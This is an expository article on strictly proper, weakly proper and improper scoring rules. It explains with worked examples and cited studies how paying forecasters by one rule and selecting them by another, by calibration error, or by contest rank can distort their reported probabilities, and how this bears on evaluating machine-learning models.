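# Mixing proper and improper scoring rules when evaluating forecasters and AI systems

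## Scoring rules and the difference between rewarding and selecting

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Meteorologists, economists and developers of machine-learning systems use scoring rules to judge probability forecasts, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. An evaluator can use the scores to reward forecasters, by setting a person's pay or guiding a model's training, or to choose among them. The evaluator can use a different rule for each purpose.

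Suppose an organisation hires people to put probabilities on yes-or-no events. It pays them by the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with smaller gaps earning more. At the end of the year it renews the contracts of those with the most correct calls, where a call is correct if the stated probability fell on the right side of 50%. Under the Brier score, a forecaster earns the most on average by stating exactly what she believes. But whether she states 70% or 95% makes no difference to her number of correct calls. Can the organisation combine the two rules and still get honest probabilities?

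The concern that scoring can distort forecasts goes back to weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to analyse the weather, and so end up "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a score that could not push a forecaster in any undesirable direction, and proposed what is now called the Brier score.

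### Belief, report and expected score

The forecaster's belief, p, is the probability she assigns to an event, and her report, r, is the probability she states. Her expected score is p times her score if the event happens, plus (1 − p) times her score if it does not. The theory assumes that she picks the report with the highest expected score.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every belief a forecaster might hold, reporting that belief is the only way to maximize the expected score. It is weakly proper if honesty always maximizes the expected score but other reports sometimes do equally well. It is improper if, for some belief, a different report has a higher expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses "proper" for both strictly and weakly proper rules, while *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) uses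 it only for strictly proper ones. The difference matters because even a rule that always gives a score of zero is weakly proper.

Four rules recur throughout the subject. Higher is better for all of them except the Brier score, which is a loss.

| Rule | If the event happens | If it does not | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (a loss) | (1 − r)² | r² | strictly proper |
| Logarithmic | ln r | ln(1 − r) | strictly proper |
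| Linear | r | 1 − r | improper |
| Accuracy | 1 if r is above ½, 0 if below | 0 if r is above ½, 1 if below | weakly proper |

A report of exactly one half earns half a point for accuracy. Brier's original formula adds the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", which doubles every score and makes 2 the worst possible. The single-gap version in the table is now more common for yes-or-no events.

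Suppose the forecaster's belief is 0.7. Her expected results under each rule, for five possible reports, are these:

| Report | Brier loss | Logarithmic score | Linear score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.37 | −0.95 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | −0.63 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The Brier column comes from the expected loss, which equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term is 0.21 for a belief of 0.7, and no report can change it. The second is the squared gap between the report r and the belief p, which is zero only when the two are equal. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, use this decomposition to show that the Brier score is strictly proper.

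The linear score awards the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster can raise her average score by exaggerating all the way to certainty. The problem is not limited to yes-or-no events. In Neyman's example, a friend believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. She scores 0.54 on average if she reports these beliefs and 0.7 if she says sun is certain. Subtracting half the sum of the squares of the stated probabilities from the linear score gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, apart from a constant. The sum of squares is larger for concentrated forecasts, so the extra term penalizes confidence just enough that exaggerating no longer raises the average score.

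Unlike the linear score, accuracy alone never gives a forecaster a reason to lie. If she believes 0.7, she expects to be right 70% of the time whether she says 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. She has a reason to report a probability above one half, but no reason to prefer one such report over another. Nearly all of what her probability conveys therefore depends on her habits or on whatever other incentives she has.

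Multiplying a strictly proper rule by a positive number and adding a constant leaves it strictly proper, so the organisation can base pay on the score. It could pay $100 minus $100 times the Brier loss. A forecaster whose belief is 0.7 then earns $79 on average by reporting it honestly and $75 by reporting 0.9. Reporting 0.75 loses only 25 cents on average, because strict propriety guarantees that honesty pays best but not by how much. Not every rescaling preserves propriety. Meteorologists often divide a forecaster's improvement over a benchmark by the largest improvement possible, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that such "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

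### Why every strictly convex curve gives a strictly proper rule

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and one construction produces them. Draw a strictly convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that sags below the straight line between any two of its points. When the forecaster reports r, draw the straight line that touches the curve at r. The height of that line at 1 is her score if the event happens, and its height at 0 is her score if it does not. With G′(r) for the slope of the curve at r, the two scores are

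G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens, and G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not.

A forecaster's report selects the line that touches the curve G at that report. If her belief is p, her expected score is the average of the line's heights at 1 and 0, weighted by p and 1 − p. Because the line is straight, this average is its height at p. A strictly convex curve lies above each line that touches it, except at the point of contact. She therefore maximizes her expected score by reporting p, which gives her G(p). Any other report lowers her expected score by the vertical gap at p between the curve and the line she chose.

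The curve for the Brier score, taken as a reward, is G(p) = −p(1 − p). At a belief of 0.7, its height is −0.21. The tangent to the curve at 0.9 has a height of −0.09 there and a slope of 0.8, so its height at 0.7 is −0.25. With their signs reversed, −0.21 and −0.25 are the two losses in the table.

The same picture explains the other two verdicts. The curve for accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p, a V with its point at one half. It is convex but not strictly convex, and all reports above one half tie because they share the line that runs along the right arm of the V. The linear score gives an honest forecaster p² + (1 − p)², which is a strictly convex curve. But the line for each report is only half as steep as the tangent there, so it cuts through the curve, and a forecaster can get above the curve by reporting a probability further from one half.

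Conversely, every strictly proper rule arises from such a curve, provided its expected scores are finite (minus infinity is also allowed, to include the logarithmic score). John McCarthy stated the result for finitely many outcomes in 1956, Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous general version. The argument also applies beyond probabilities. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) proves algebraically that a strictly convex function yields a score that is uniquely best at the true mean of any quantity with a finite mean. A probability is the special case in which the quantity is 1 or 0.

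The evaluator is free to choose the curve, so the choice needs a reason. How sharply the curve bends at a given probability determines how heavily a small misreport there is penalized. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere. The logarithmic curve bends more and more towards 0 and 1, so a report of zero for an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. The accuracy curve bends only at one half. Following work by Mark Schervish, Gneiting and Raftery connect the bend to the people who use forecasts. A user who must decide whether to act has a threshold probability at which acting becomes worthwhile, and a proper rule amounts to a set of weights on those thresholds. Accuracy is therefore the right measure for a user who acts whenever an event is more likely than not, but a poor one for somebody deciding on an evacuation at 10%.

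### Calibration error

Evaluators often report calibration error alongside the score. This is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. They compute it by grouping forecasts by stated probability and comparing each group with its outcomes. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained after only half of those between 80% and 100%, so the forecaster needed to adjust the probability scale.

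Calibration error is computed over a batch of forecasts, and it can be low even when the forecasts are uninformative. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three days out of ten. Somebody who said 30% every day would have had a calibration error of zero without distinguishing the rainy days from the dry ones. The Brier loss of that constant forecast, in the single-gap version, is 0.21, compared with about 0.10 for the forecasts the bureau's forecaster actually made. Small groups cause another problem. If a group contains one forecast, the gap between the stated probability and the "frequency" is exactly 1 minus the linear score, so the best report is again 0 or 1.

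### Paying, training and selecting

Gneiting and Raftery list several uses for a scoring rule: encouraging careful and honest forecasts, measuring their quality, rewarding forecasters and ranking them. For the organisation with the panel, the important distinction is between the reward rule, which it uses to pay forecasters or train models, and the selection rule, which it uses to pick, rank, hire or deploy them.

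The theory of scoring rules applies most directly to payment, which for a person means anything of value that depends on the score. The statistician I. J. Good, who proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, even suggested that the UK Met Office's funding should vary with it, as Bröcker and Smith recount. Such payment can influence a forecaster's report because she knows the rule and can compare the possible reports before choosing one. It works only to the extent that she cares about the average payment, since someone who dislikes risk may shade her reports to make her income steadier. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that proper-score payments are rare outside experimental laboratories and that most real settings are contests, which create their own incentives.

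Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its average score over many past cases. With the logarithmic score, this is maximum likelihood, the most common way of fitting a probability model to data and the way language models learn to predict the next word of a text. The model receives no fee, and the procedure works even if the model has no goals and no knowledge of the scoring formula. "Belief" is also used more loosely here, to mean the probability that the information in the model supports, and there is no guarantee that the model states that probability.

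Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that a rule is strictly proper exactly when the best expected score goes to the model whose stated probabilities match the true probabilities given its inputs. This result assumes unlimited data. When training on a finite sample, different strictly proper rules can lead the same model to different answers.

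When an evaluator selects among forecasters, the forecasts are already in, and the evaluator compares their average scores. Bröcker and Smith argue that propriety still matters at this point, even though the scoring rule can no longer affect what forecasters report, because an improper rule can favor a worse forecast over one that gives the true probabilities. Suppose many events each have a 10% chance of happening. One forecaster says 10% every time, a second says 1%, and a third says 25%. The linear score puts the second ahead of the first, by 0.89 to 0.82, though the first is exactly right. Accuracy gives all three the same score, since each forecast counts as a "no" and is correct 90% of the time.

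Every strictly proper rule ranks the first forecaster highest, but these rules can disagree about the other two. The Brier loss is lower for the one who says 1% (0.098 against 0.113), while the logarithmic score is better for the one who says 25% (−0.40 against −0.47), because it penalizes near-certainty more heavily when the unlikely event occurs. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that rankings of imperfect forecasters can depend on the rule even with infinitely many forecasts, and the only remedy they see is to choose a rule that suits the application. An evaluator may therefore have a sound reason to select by something other than the reward rule, because the people who use the forecasts may care about one threshold far more than the rest.

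The organisation with the panel cannot separate rewarding forecasters from selecting them, because a renewed contract is worth money and a forecaster who knows how renewals work will count it as part of her compensation. By contrast, a model whose parameters are fixed cannot adjust its reports to the test a developer uses to select it, unless the results of that test influence later training.

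## Rewarding by one rule and selecting by another

If an organisation pays forecasters by the Brier score but renews their contracts by some other score, each report affects both a forecaster's pay and her chance of renewal. In the simplest case, there is one forecaster and she has no rivals. Let S be the score that sets her pay and T the score that decides her renewal, with higher values better for both. Suppose each extra point of T raises her chance of renewal by a fixed amount, which is worth as much to her as k points of S. She then picks the report with the highest expected value of S + kT. If she does not care about renewal, or does not know that it depends on T, k is zero.

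It is a strong assumption that every point is worth the same to a forecaster. Selecting only the top scorer violates this assumption, and Witkowski and colleagues show that forecasters then have a reason to exaggerate even when the score is strictly proper.

### Accuracy as the selection score

If T is accuracy, which is weakly proper, an honest report maximizes her expected T, though other reports may tie with it. Only an honest report maximizes her expected S. Any other report therefore lowers the first term and cannot raise the second, so the sum is strictly proper however large k is. The same argument holds for every weakly proper selection score. The result also follows from the convex curves behind the scores, because a strictly convex curve plus a convex one is strictly convex.

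Suppose the organisation pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier loss, and each correct call is worth $10 to the forecaster in better prospects of renewal. If she thinks an event has a probability of 0.7, she expects $79 + $7 = $86 from reporting 0.7, $75 + $7 = $82 from reporting 0.9, and $63 + $3 = $66 from reporting 0.3. A lone forecaster therefore still does best by reporting honestly when Brier pay is combined with renewal based on correct calls. The same is true if renewal requires a fixed number of correct calls, such as 60 out of 100, and the events are independent, because an honest report gives each call its best chance of being right.

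The result depends on the cutoff of one half. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) classes accuracy as improper at cutoffs other than one half or the overall frequency of the event. Its running example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidance often recommends advanced surgery from a probability of 10%. If a doctor believes that a patient's probability is 20%, an honest report counts as a call of "malignant" and has a 20% chance of being right, while a report just under 10% counts as "benign" and has an 80% chance. With the Brier payments above, that misreport costs the doctor about $1 on average, so any bonus above about $1.67 per correct call makes it worthwhile.

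Weighting the errors by how much harm they do removes the problem. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour that gets the right surgery, so a missed malignancy should count nine times as much as a false alarm. With penalties of 0.9 and 0.1, the doctor expects to lose 0.08 by calling the tumour malignant and 0.18 by calling it benign. This weighted accuracy is weakly proper again, and the evaluator can safely add it to a strictly proper reward.

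### The linear score as the selection score

Now suppose the organisation renews by the linear score. With the negative Brier loss as S, her expected total for a report r is

−p(1 − p) − (r − p)² + k[pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

The slope of this expression in r is −2(r − p) + k(2p − 1). Setting it to zero gives her best report,

r = p + k(p − ½),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 when the formula goes outside that range. With a belief of 0.7 and a k of 0.5, she reports 0.8. The move costs her 0.01 in expected Brier score and brings 0.02 in expected selection value.

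Higher pay makes k smaller, because each point of T is then worth fewer points of S. Suppose a point of linear score is worth $50 to her:

| Pay per point of Brier score | k | Report at a belief of 0.7 | Reports certainty for beliefs above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| $100 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| $200 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| $1,000 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

If the selection score T is smooth and its expected value slopes at the honest report, no finite payment removes the shift entirely. Expected S is smooth and peaks at the honest report, so a small step away lowers it by an amount proportional to the square of the step. The same step, taken in the right direction, raises expected T by an amount proportional to the step itself. For any positive k, the gain exceeds the loss when the step is small enough. A few improper scores have no slope at the honest report. For example,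 a selection score that rewarded a high Brier loss would not shift the report as long as k stayed below 1.

An evaluator who knew k could correct much of the distortion by inverting the formula. If k is 0.5, for example, a report of 0.8 implies a belief of 0.7. But every belief above 0.83 produces a report of 1, so the evaluator could not tell those beliefs apart. The evaluator would also have to know what selection is worth to each forecaster.

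The algebra assumes she cares only about her average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 probability of success and is paid 100 minus 100 times the Brier loss. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected 81.25, while a report of 0.5 pays 75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst chooses the certain 75. In the paper's model of risk aversion, multiplying every payment by ten has the same effect as making the analyst ten times as risk-averse, so raising the pay to discourage exaggeration can lead an analyst to hedge.

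Liu and Saona also identify the rules that keep an analyst honest at every level of risk aversion. For a yes-or-no event, and leaving aside reports of certainty, either the payment does not depend on the report, or the rule pays one fixed amount when the outcome the analyst called more likely occurs and a smaller fixed amount when it does not. The second kind of rule amounts to scoring accuracy. An evaluator who wants honest reports at every level of risk aversion therefore loses nearly everything the probability could convey beyond which outcome is more likely.

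### A forecaster who is indifferent to selection

When k is zero, a strictly proper S gives the forecaster an incentive to be honest, whatever T is. But the evaluator can still choose the worse forecaster, as in the earlier example of events with a 10% chance. If events happen 70% of the time instead, an exaggerator who always says 100% gets a better linear score than an honest forecaster who says 70%, by 0.70 to 0.58. The two tie on accuracy, and the honest forecaster does better only on the Brier score, with a loss of 0.21 against 0.30.

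Under the linear score, collecting more data makes choosing the wrong forecaster more likely. The exaggerator scores 0.3 more than the honest forecaster on each event that happens and 0.3 less on each that does not, so the exaggerator leads whenever more than half of the events happen. If the events are independent, the exaggerator leads with a probability of 85% after ten events and above 99.99% after a hundred. Under the Brier score, the honest forecaster leads with a probability of 85% after ten events and above 99.9% after a hundred.

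The linear score equals 1 minus the absolute error, the gap between report and outcome, so evaluators may meet it in that form. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, note that absolute error is not proper either. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for machine learning and actuarial work, explains that the report that minimizes expected absolute error is the median of the outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the likelier of the two.

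*Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models* (2026) compares ways of rescaling the input data for models of how bridges deteriorate. Some of the rescaling methods tied on accuracy, but their logarithmic losses differed by a factor of about ten.

Measures that depend only on the order of the probabilities have a similar weakness. The most common is the area under the ROC curve, which for ADNEX is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of malignancy to a random patient with a malignant tumour than to one with a benign tumour. It was 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the area unchanged, although the probabilities would then be too low to justify advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk.

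### Calibration error as the selection rule

An uninformative forecaster can have a low calibration error, as in Brier's example of the constant 30%, and the error can even be lower than that of an honest, well-informed forecaster. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. One forecaster knows each probability and states it, while another says 50% every time. The informed forecaster's reports are almost surely all different, so each forms its own group with a "frequency" of 0 or 1, and her calibration error is about 0.48. The constant forecaster's reports form a single group, and over 10,000 events his expected calibration error is about 0.004. The informed forecaster still has the better Brier loss, 0.241 against 0.250.

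Sorting the reports into wider groups shrinks the gap without closing it. With ten groups of 1,000 forecasts each, the informed forecaster's expected error falls to about 0.012, still three times that of the constant forecaster. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show more generally, in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, that with n forecasts in m groups, the honest forecaster's error is on the order of √(m/n) and the constant forecaster's on the order of 1/√n. Both errors are entirely sampling noise, which is smaller for the constant forecaster because all the forecasts share one group. Hartline and colleagues prove the stronger result that, under the standard calibration measures, replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never increases the error, whatever outcomes occur.

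Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, turned this into a test of current practice. They took a widely used image classifier and left its choice of label alone, but replaced its confidence in every choice with one constant, its average accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. They then compared this version with temperature scaling, a standard correction that softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one fitted factor. The results on 40,000 other images were these:

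| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Logarithmic loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

An evaluator who looked only at accuracy and calibration error would choose the constant version, even though it gives easy and hard images the same confidence. Either strictly proper score would have revealed this flaw. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential calibration papers that report only or mainly accuracy and calibration error. They want new work to report a strictly proper score as well, though they don't dispute those papers' findings.

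The failure also arises unintentionally. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) fits simple point-based risk models to telemarketing data. In one model, rounding had reduced every coefficient except the constant to zero, so the model gave every person a risk of 11.9%. The true frequency was 11.3%, and the resulting calibration error of 0.6% on the training data was the lowest of all the methods compared. Only the area under the ROC curve, at 0.500, showed that the model was no better than chance at telling people apart. The study therefore selected its settings by that measure instead of calibration error.

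### Selection among many models

Selection alone can produce the same distortion as strategic reporting, provided that the candidates vary. Suppose a developer trains 100 models with the Brier score, and each one accidentally stretches or shrinks its probabilities around ½ by some factor c. The factors follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A model's expected linear score on an event of probability p is ½ + 2c(p − ½)², so with enough test data, selecting by linear score picks the model with the largest factor.

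The largest of 100 such factors is about 1.25 on average. The winning model therefore reports 0.75 when the right probability is 0.7, as a strategic forecaster with a k of 0.25 would. With ten candidates, the largest factor is about 1.15 and the report is 0.73, so searching more candidates produces a more distorted winner. Selecting by the Brier score would pick the model with the factor closest to 1, while the winner's factor would be random if the models were selected by accuracy.

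Selecting by calibration error is also risky because the winner can depend on how the evaluator groups the forecasts. Lu and colleagues applied temperature scaling to checkpoints of a small image classifier (versions saved at different points in training), then calculated the usual calibration error for each, once with 5 groups and once with 2,000. The relation between calibration error and predictive quality reversed when the number of groups changed, so a developer choosing a checkpoint could reach opposite conclusions from the same forecasts.

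Hartline and colleagues offer a calibration measure without this bias. It splits the range of reports in two, adds up the gaps between report and outcome on each side, squares the two totals and averages the result over all possible splits. Like the expected Brier loss, its expected value has one part that is zero for honest reports and another that reflects the randomness of the outcomes, which no report can change. Unlike the Brier loss, it tends to zero for a calibrated forecaster as the number of forecasts grows, so it measures calibration. Lu and colleagues prove that under any such measure a more informative calibrated forecaster never has a higher expected error than a less informative one, and their version for several classes kept a stable ranking of the checkpoints. But this guarantee only covers averages. In the example with probabilities between one third and two thirds, the informed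 forecaster's expected error is only about 4% below the constant forecaster's, so chance can easily reverse their order in a single test set.

The repair also works only for forecasts made as a batch. A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can use later reports to cover up earlier bad luck. Suppose she has said 50% for 100 coin flips and 54 came up heads. If she now says 50% for eight events that she knows will not happen, her 50% group has 54 successes out of 108, and its error is zero. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) examined a wide range of calibration measures in this sequential setting and found that forecasters can gain a lot by misreporting under almost all of them. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can be exactly truthful in this setting if it also vanishes for calibrated forecasters and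 stays positive for miscalibrated ones. Approximately truthful measures do exist.

### When strictly proper rules disagree

Selecting by a second strictly proper rule avoids all of these failures, since the sum of two strictly proper rules is strictly proper and both put true probabilities first. What remains is the disagreement over imperfect forecasters noted earlier. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, measured it on forecasts of world events from a public website. They found ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions, and ranked them by the Brier score, the logarithmic score and a third strictly proper rule that gives most weight to high probabilities. Four of the ten show how far the rankings diverged:

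| Forecaster | Brier rank | Logarithmic rank | Rank under the third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| No. 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| No. 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No. 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Each rule had a different winner, and the correlation between the Brier and logarithmic rankings of all ten people was only 0.15. Forecaster 1 came third by the Brier score but last by the logarithmic score, which heavily penalized the wrong forecasts among his or her many extreme probabilities. With ten people and 21 questions, a few confident mistakes can change a ranking a lot, so the 0.15 correlation is weak evidence about larger panels. The example does show that an organisation that pays by the Brier score and renews contracts by the logarithmic score could dismiss one of its best-paid forecasters, even though the arrangement gives nobody a reason to lie.

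Merkle and Steyvers took their third rule from a family with two adjustable parameters. Raising both parameters together concentrates the rule's weight around a single threshold, and in the limit the rule becomes accuracy or its cost-weighted version. Well before the limit, the rule is strictly proper only in a technical sense. Under one member of the family, a forecaster who always says 85% and one who always says 50% get practically equal scores.

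The choice of rule also affects models that cannot express the true answer. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, fitted restricted families of models to a weighted sum of strictly proper losses for different quantities, such as the average of an outcome and the average of its square. When the family did not include the truth, changing the weights changed which model fitted best, and in their simulations the most accurate estimate often came from setting one weight to zero. So if a strictly proper T is added to a strictly proper S, a person who can state any probability still does best by being honest, but training can produce a different model.

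### Offsetting a forecaster's stake in the decision

An organisation that wants to keep an improper selection score can deduct what selection is worth to a forecaster from her pay. If she gains kT from selection, paying her S − kT leaves her with S in total. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, develops this idea for experts who care about the decision their forecast will influence, such as a division head whose demand estimate determines whether the company funds her product.

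Suppose a firm launches a product if a manager puts the probability of high demand at 60% or more. The launch is worth $20 to her, and she earns $100 minus $100 times the Brier loss. If she believes the probability is 50% and reports it honestly, she expects to earn $75, and the product isn't launched. If she reports 60% instead, she expects to earn $74 and gets the launch, for a total of $94. She will report 60% whenever her belief is between about 15% and 60%, because exaggerating then lowers her expected earnings by less than $20.

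Boutilier's remedy is to deduct $20 from her pay whenever the firm launches. The launch then makes no difference to her total, and if she believes the chance is 50%, she expects to earn $75 by reporting it honestly and $74 by reporting 60%. Boutilier proves that every proper payment rule in this setting is a proper score minus the expert's stake in the decision that follows. The manager doesn't need to know the 60% threshold in advance, as long as the firm promises to deduct her stake in whatever decision it makes. Hiding the threshold without making the deduction would weaken her motive to misreport but not eliminate it.

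If the payments are small compared with her stake, the deduction may leave her expecting to lose money by taking part. To ensure that she never does better by refusing to forecast, the firm has to set the payments high enough that honesty is worth at least as much to her as getting her favourite decision for free. Boutilier concludes that a decision-maker does best to consult experts whose interests are small or already aligned with the decision-maker's own.

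The firm also has to know the stake. If it knows only that the launch is worth between $16 and $20 to her and deducts $16, she may still gain up to $4 by changing the decision. Misreporting by d costs her $100 times d², so she will move her report by at most 0.2. Boutilier's general bound likewise shrinks as the uncertainty about the stake falls or as the payment curve bends more sharply. The curve needs to bend sharply only near the thresholds, where a misreport can change the decision.

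*Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) shows that if the firm asks only for a probability, it can at best bound misreporting. Suppose the manager's stake is private and could take either of two values, whatever her belief. Then no payment rule can make honesty optimal for both possible managers unless the decision ignores the report, however close the two values are. For example, if one possible manager values the launch at $20 and the other at $22, a deduction of $20 leaves the second with a reason to overstate beliefs just below 60%, while a deduction of $22 gives the first a reason to understate beliefs just above 60%.

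Asking for the stake as well as the belief avoids this problem. In Cowgill's main example, expanding a factory earns the firm 1 if demand is high and loses it 1 if demand is low, and the manager privately values the expansion at some amount between 0 and 1. The firm expands if her stated value and her stated probability of high demand add up to at least 1. She pays the firm 1 only if it expands and demand turns out low. Her expected gain from expansion is then her value plus her probability minus 1, which is at least zero exactly when the firm's rule, applied to her true value and probability, calls for expansion. She therefore has no reason to lie, but she has no strict reason to be exact either. All reports that add up to at least 1 lead to the same decision and payments, as do all reports that add up to less, so the firm makes a sound decision but may not learn her true probability.

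In other cases the firm has to pay extra to get her to report her belief honestly, which Cowgill calls implementation rent. This expense arises when the value she must state to get the expansion, plotted against her probability, bends upward at some point. The firm may do better by straightening that curve, even though some decisions will be worse. In a version of the factory example where optimistic managers also tend to have larger stakes, doing so raised the firm's payoff by about 7.1%.

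Cowgill's theorem does not rule out paying forecasters by the Brier score and renewing their contracts by correct calls, even though the value of a renewal is also private. The manager's firm must decide whether to launch before it learns what demand will be, so an inflated forecast gets her the launch whether or not it proves right. A panel's organisation renews contracts after the events, when it can compare reports with outcomes. A forecaster who reports a probability on the other side of one half from her belief therefore lowers her chance of renewal, however much she values the contract.

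## Selecting the top scorer in a forecasting contest

Suppose the organisation with the panel can renew only one contract and gives it to the forecaster with the best total Brier score. The organisation now pays and selects by the same strictly proper rule, but a forecaster who wants the contract may still gain by misreporting. She must rank first to get it, and the report most likely to rank first often doesn't have the best expected score.

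Witkowski and colleagues show how choosing the top scorer can reward exaggeration, using an example with one event and two forecasters, who believe its probability is 0.8 and 0.9. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 0.9 and the other still reports 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Reporting 0.95 therefore quadruples her chance of winning, while raising her expected Brier loss only from 0.16 to about 0.18.

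A forecaster who knows the true probability can still be certain to lose. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice says 0.5, Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not, so Alice cannot win unless she exaggerates. If she said 0 or 1, she would win half the time.

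A forecaster whose pay is proportional to her score gains the same amount from every extra point. In a contest, an extra point is worth a lot if it moves her ahead of a rival and nothing otherwise, so she may accept a lower average score in exchange for a more variable one.

### A fixed pass mark

Variability also matters when there are no rivals and the organisation renews everyone who reaches a fixed standard. Suppose the standard is a maximum average Brier loss over 100 independent events, and a forecaster believes that each event has a 70% chance of happening. Her expected loss is 0.21 if she is honest. If she gives the same report for every event, her chances of renewal are these:

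| Highest loss that passes | Chance if she reports 0.7 | Report with the best chance | Chance with that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.2% | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| 0.21 | 55% | 0.7 | 55% |
| 0.24 | 95% | 0.6 | 99% |

If she reports r, her loss is larger by 2r − 1 when the event does not happen than when it does, so reports further above one half make her average loss more variable. Under the strict standard, she passes only if unusually many events happen, and exaggerating increases how much those extra events lower her loss. Under the lenient standard, she fails only if unusually few events happen, and hedging reduces how much that shortfall raises her loss. Honesty is best when the pass mark equals her own expected loss, but a single pass mark cannot equal every forecaster's expected loss.

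The previous section showed that a pass mark for correct calls does not have this problem. A prize for the top 2% of a large field works much like a strict pass mark on the Brier score, because one person's forecasts barely affect the cutoff.

### A bonus for being best

Many forecasters care both about their score and about beating others. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two such forecasters predicting a single event. Each one's utility is a weighted mix of a proper-score payment and a bonus for doing better than the other. They found that a forecaster who cares about the bonus should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, even if the rival reports honestly.

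A simple case shows how large the exaggeration can be. Suppose each forecaster earns $100 minus $100 times the Brier loss, and values beating the other at $25. The weight on the bonus, w, is then 25/125, or 0.2. The event starts at even odds, and each forecaster receives private information about it. Given the outcome, the two pieces of information are independent. The rival is honest, and his report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. His reports tend to be higher when the event is going to happen, so a report of r beats his with probability r² if it happens and (1 − r)² if it does not. A forecaster with belief p therefore picks the r that maximizes

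−(1 − w)(r − p)² + w[pr² + (1 − p)(1 − r)²].

For w below ½, her best response is

r = ½ + (p − ½)/(1 − 2w),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 when the formula goes outside that range. With a w of 0.2, she reports 0.83 when she believes 0.7, and she reports certainty for any belief above 0.8. Moving from 0.7 to 0.83 costs her $1.78 in expected Brier pay and raises her chance of winning from 37% to 49%. Once w reaches ½, she reports 0 or 1 for every belief except exactly ½.

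Lichtendahl and Winkler also studied the equilibrium when both forecasters care about the bonus, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In the simple case, if both have a w of 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which a forecaster who believes 0.7 reports about 0.77, and one whose belief is above about 0.78 reports certainty. The report at 0.7 is less extreme than it would be against an honest rival, because an exaggerating rival's reports are further apart and a slightly more extreme report overtakes fewer of them.

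Exaggeration can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. When she competes against the honest rival, events to which she gives an 83% chance happen only 70% of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler show how a decision-maker who understands the incentives can adjust the reports and remain well calibrated, although in the simple case the decision-maker still can't tell which belief led to a report of certainty. They also propose "joint scoring rules", based on sharing business between the forecasters. These rules are strictly proper and are meant to replace competition with cooperation.

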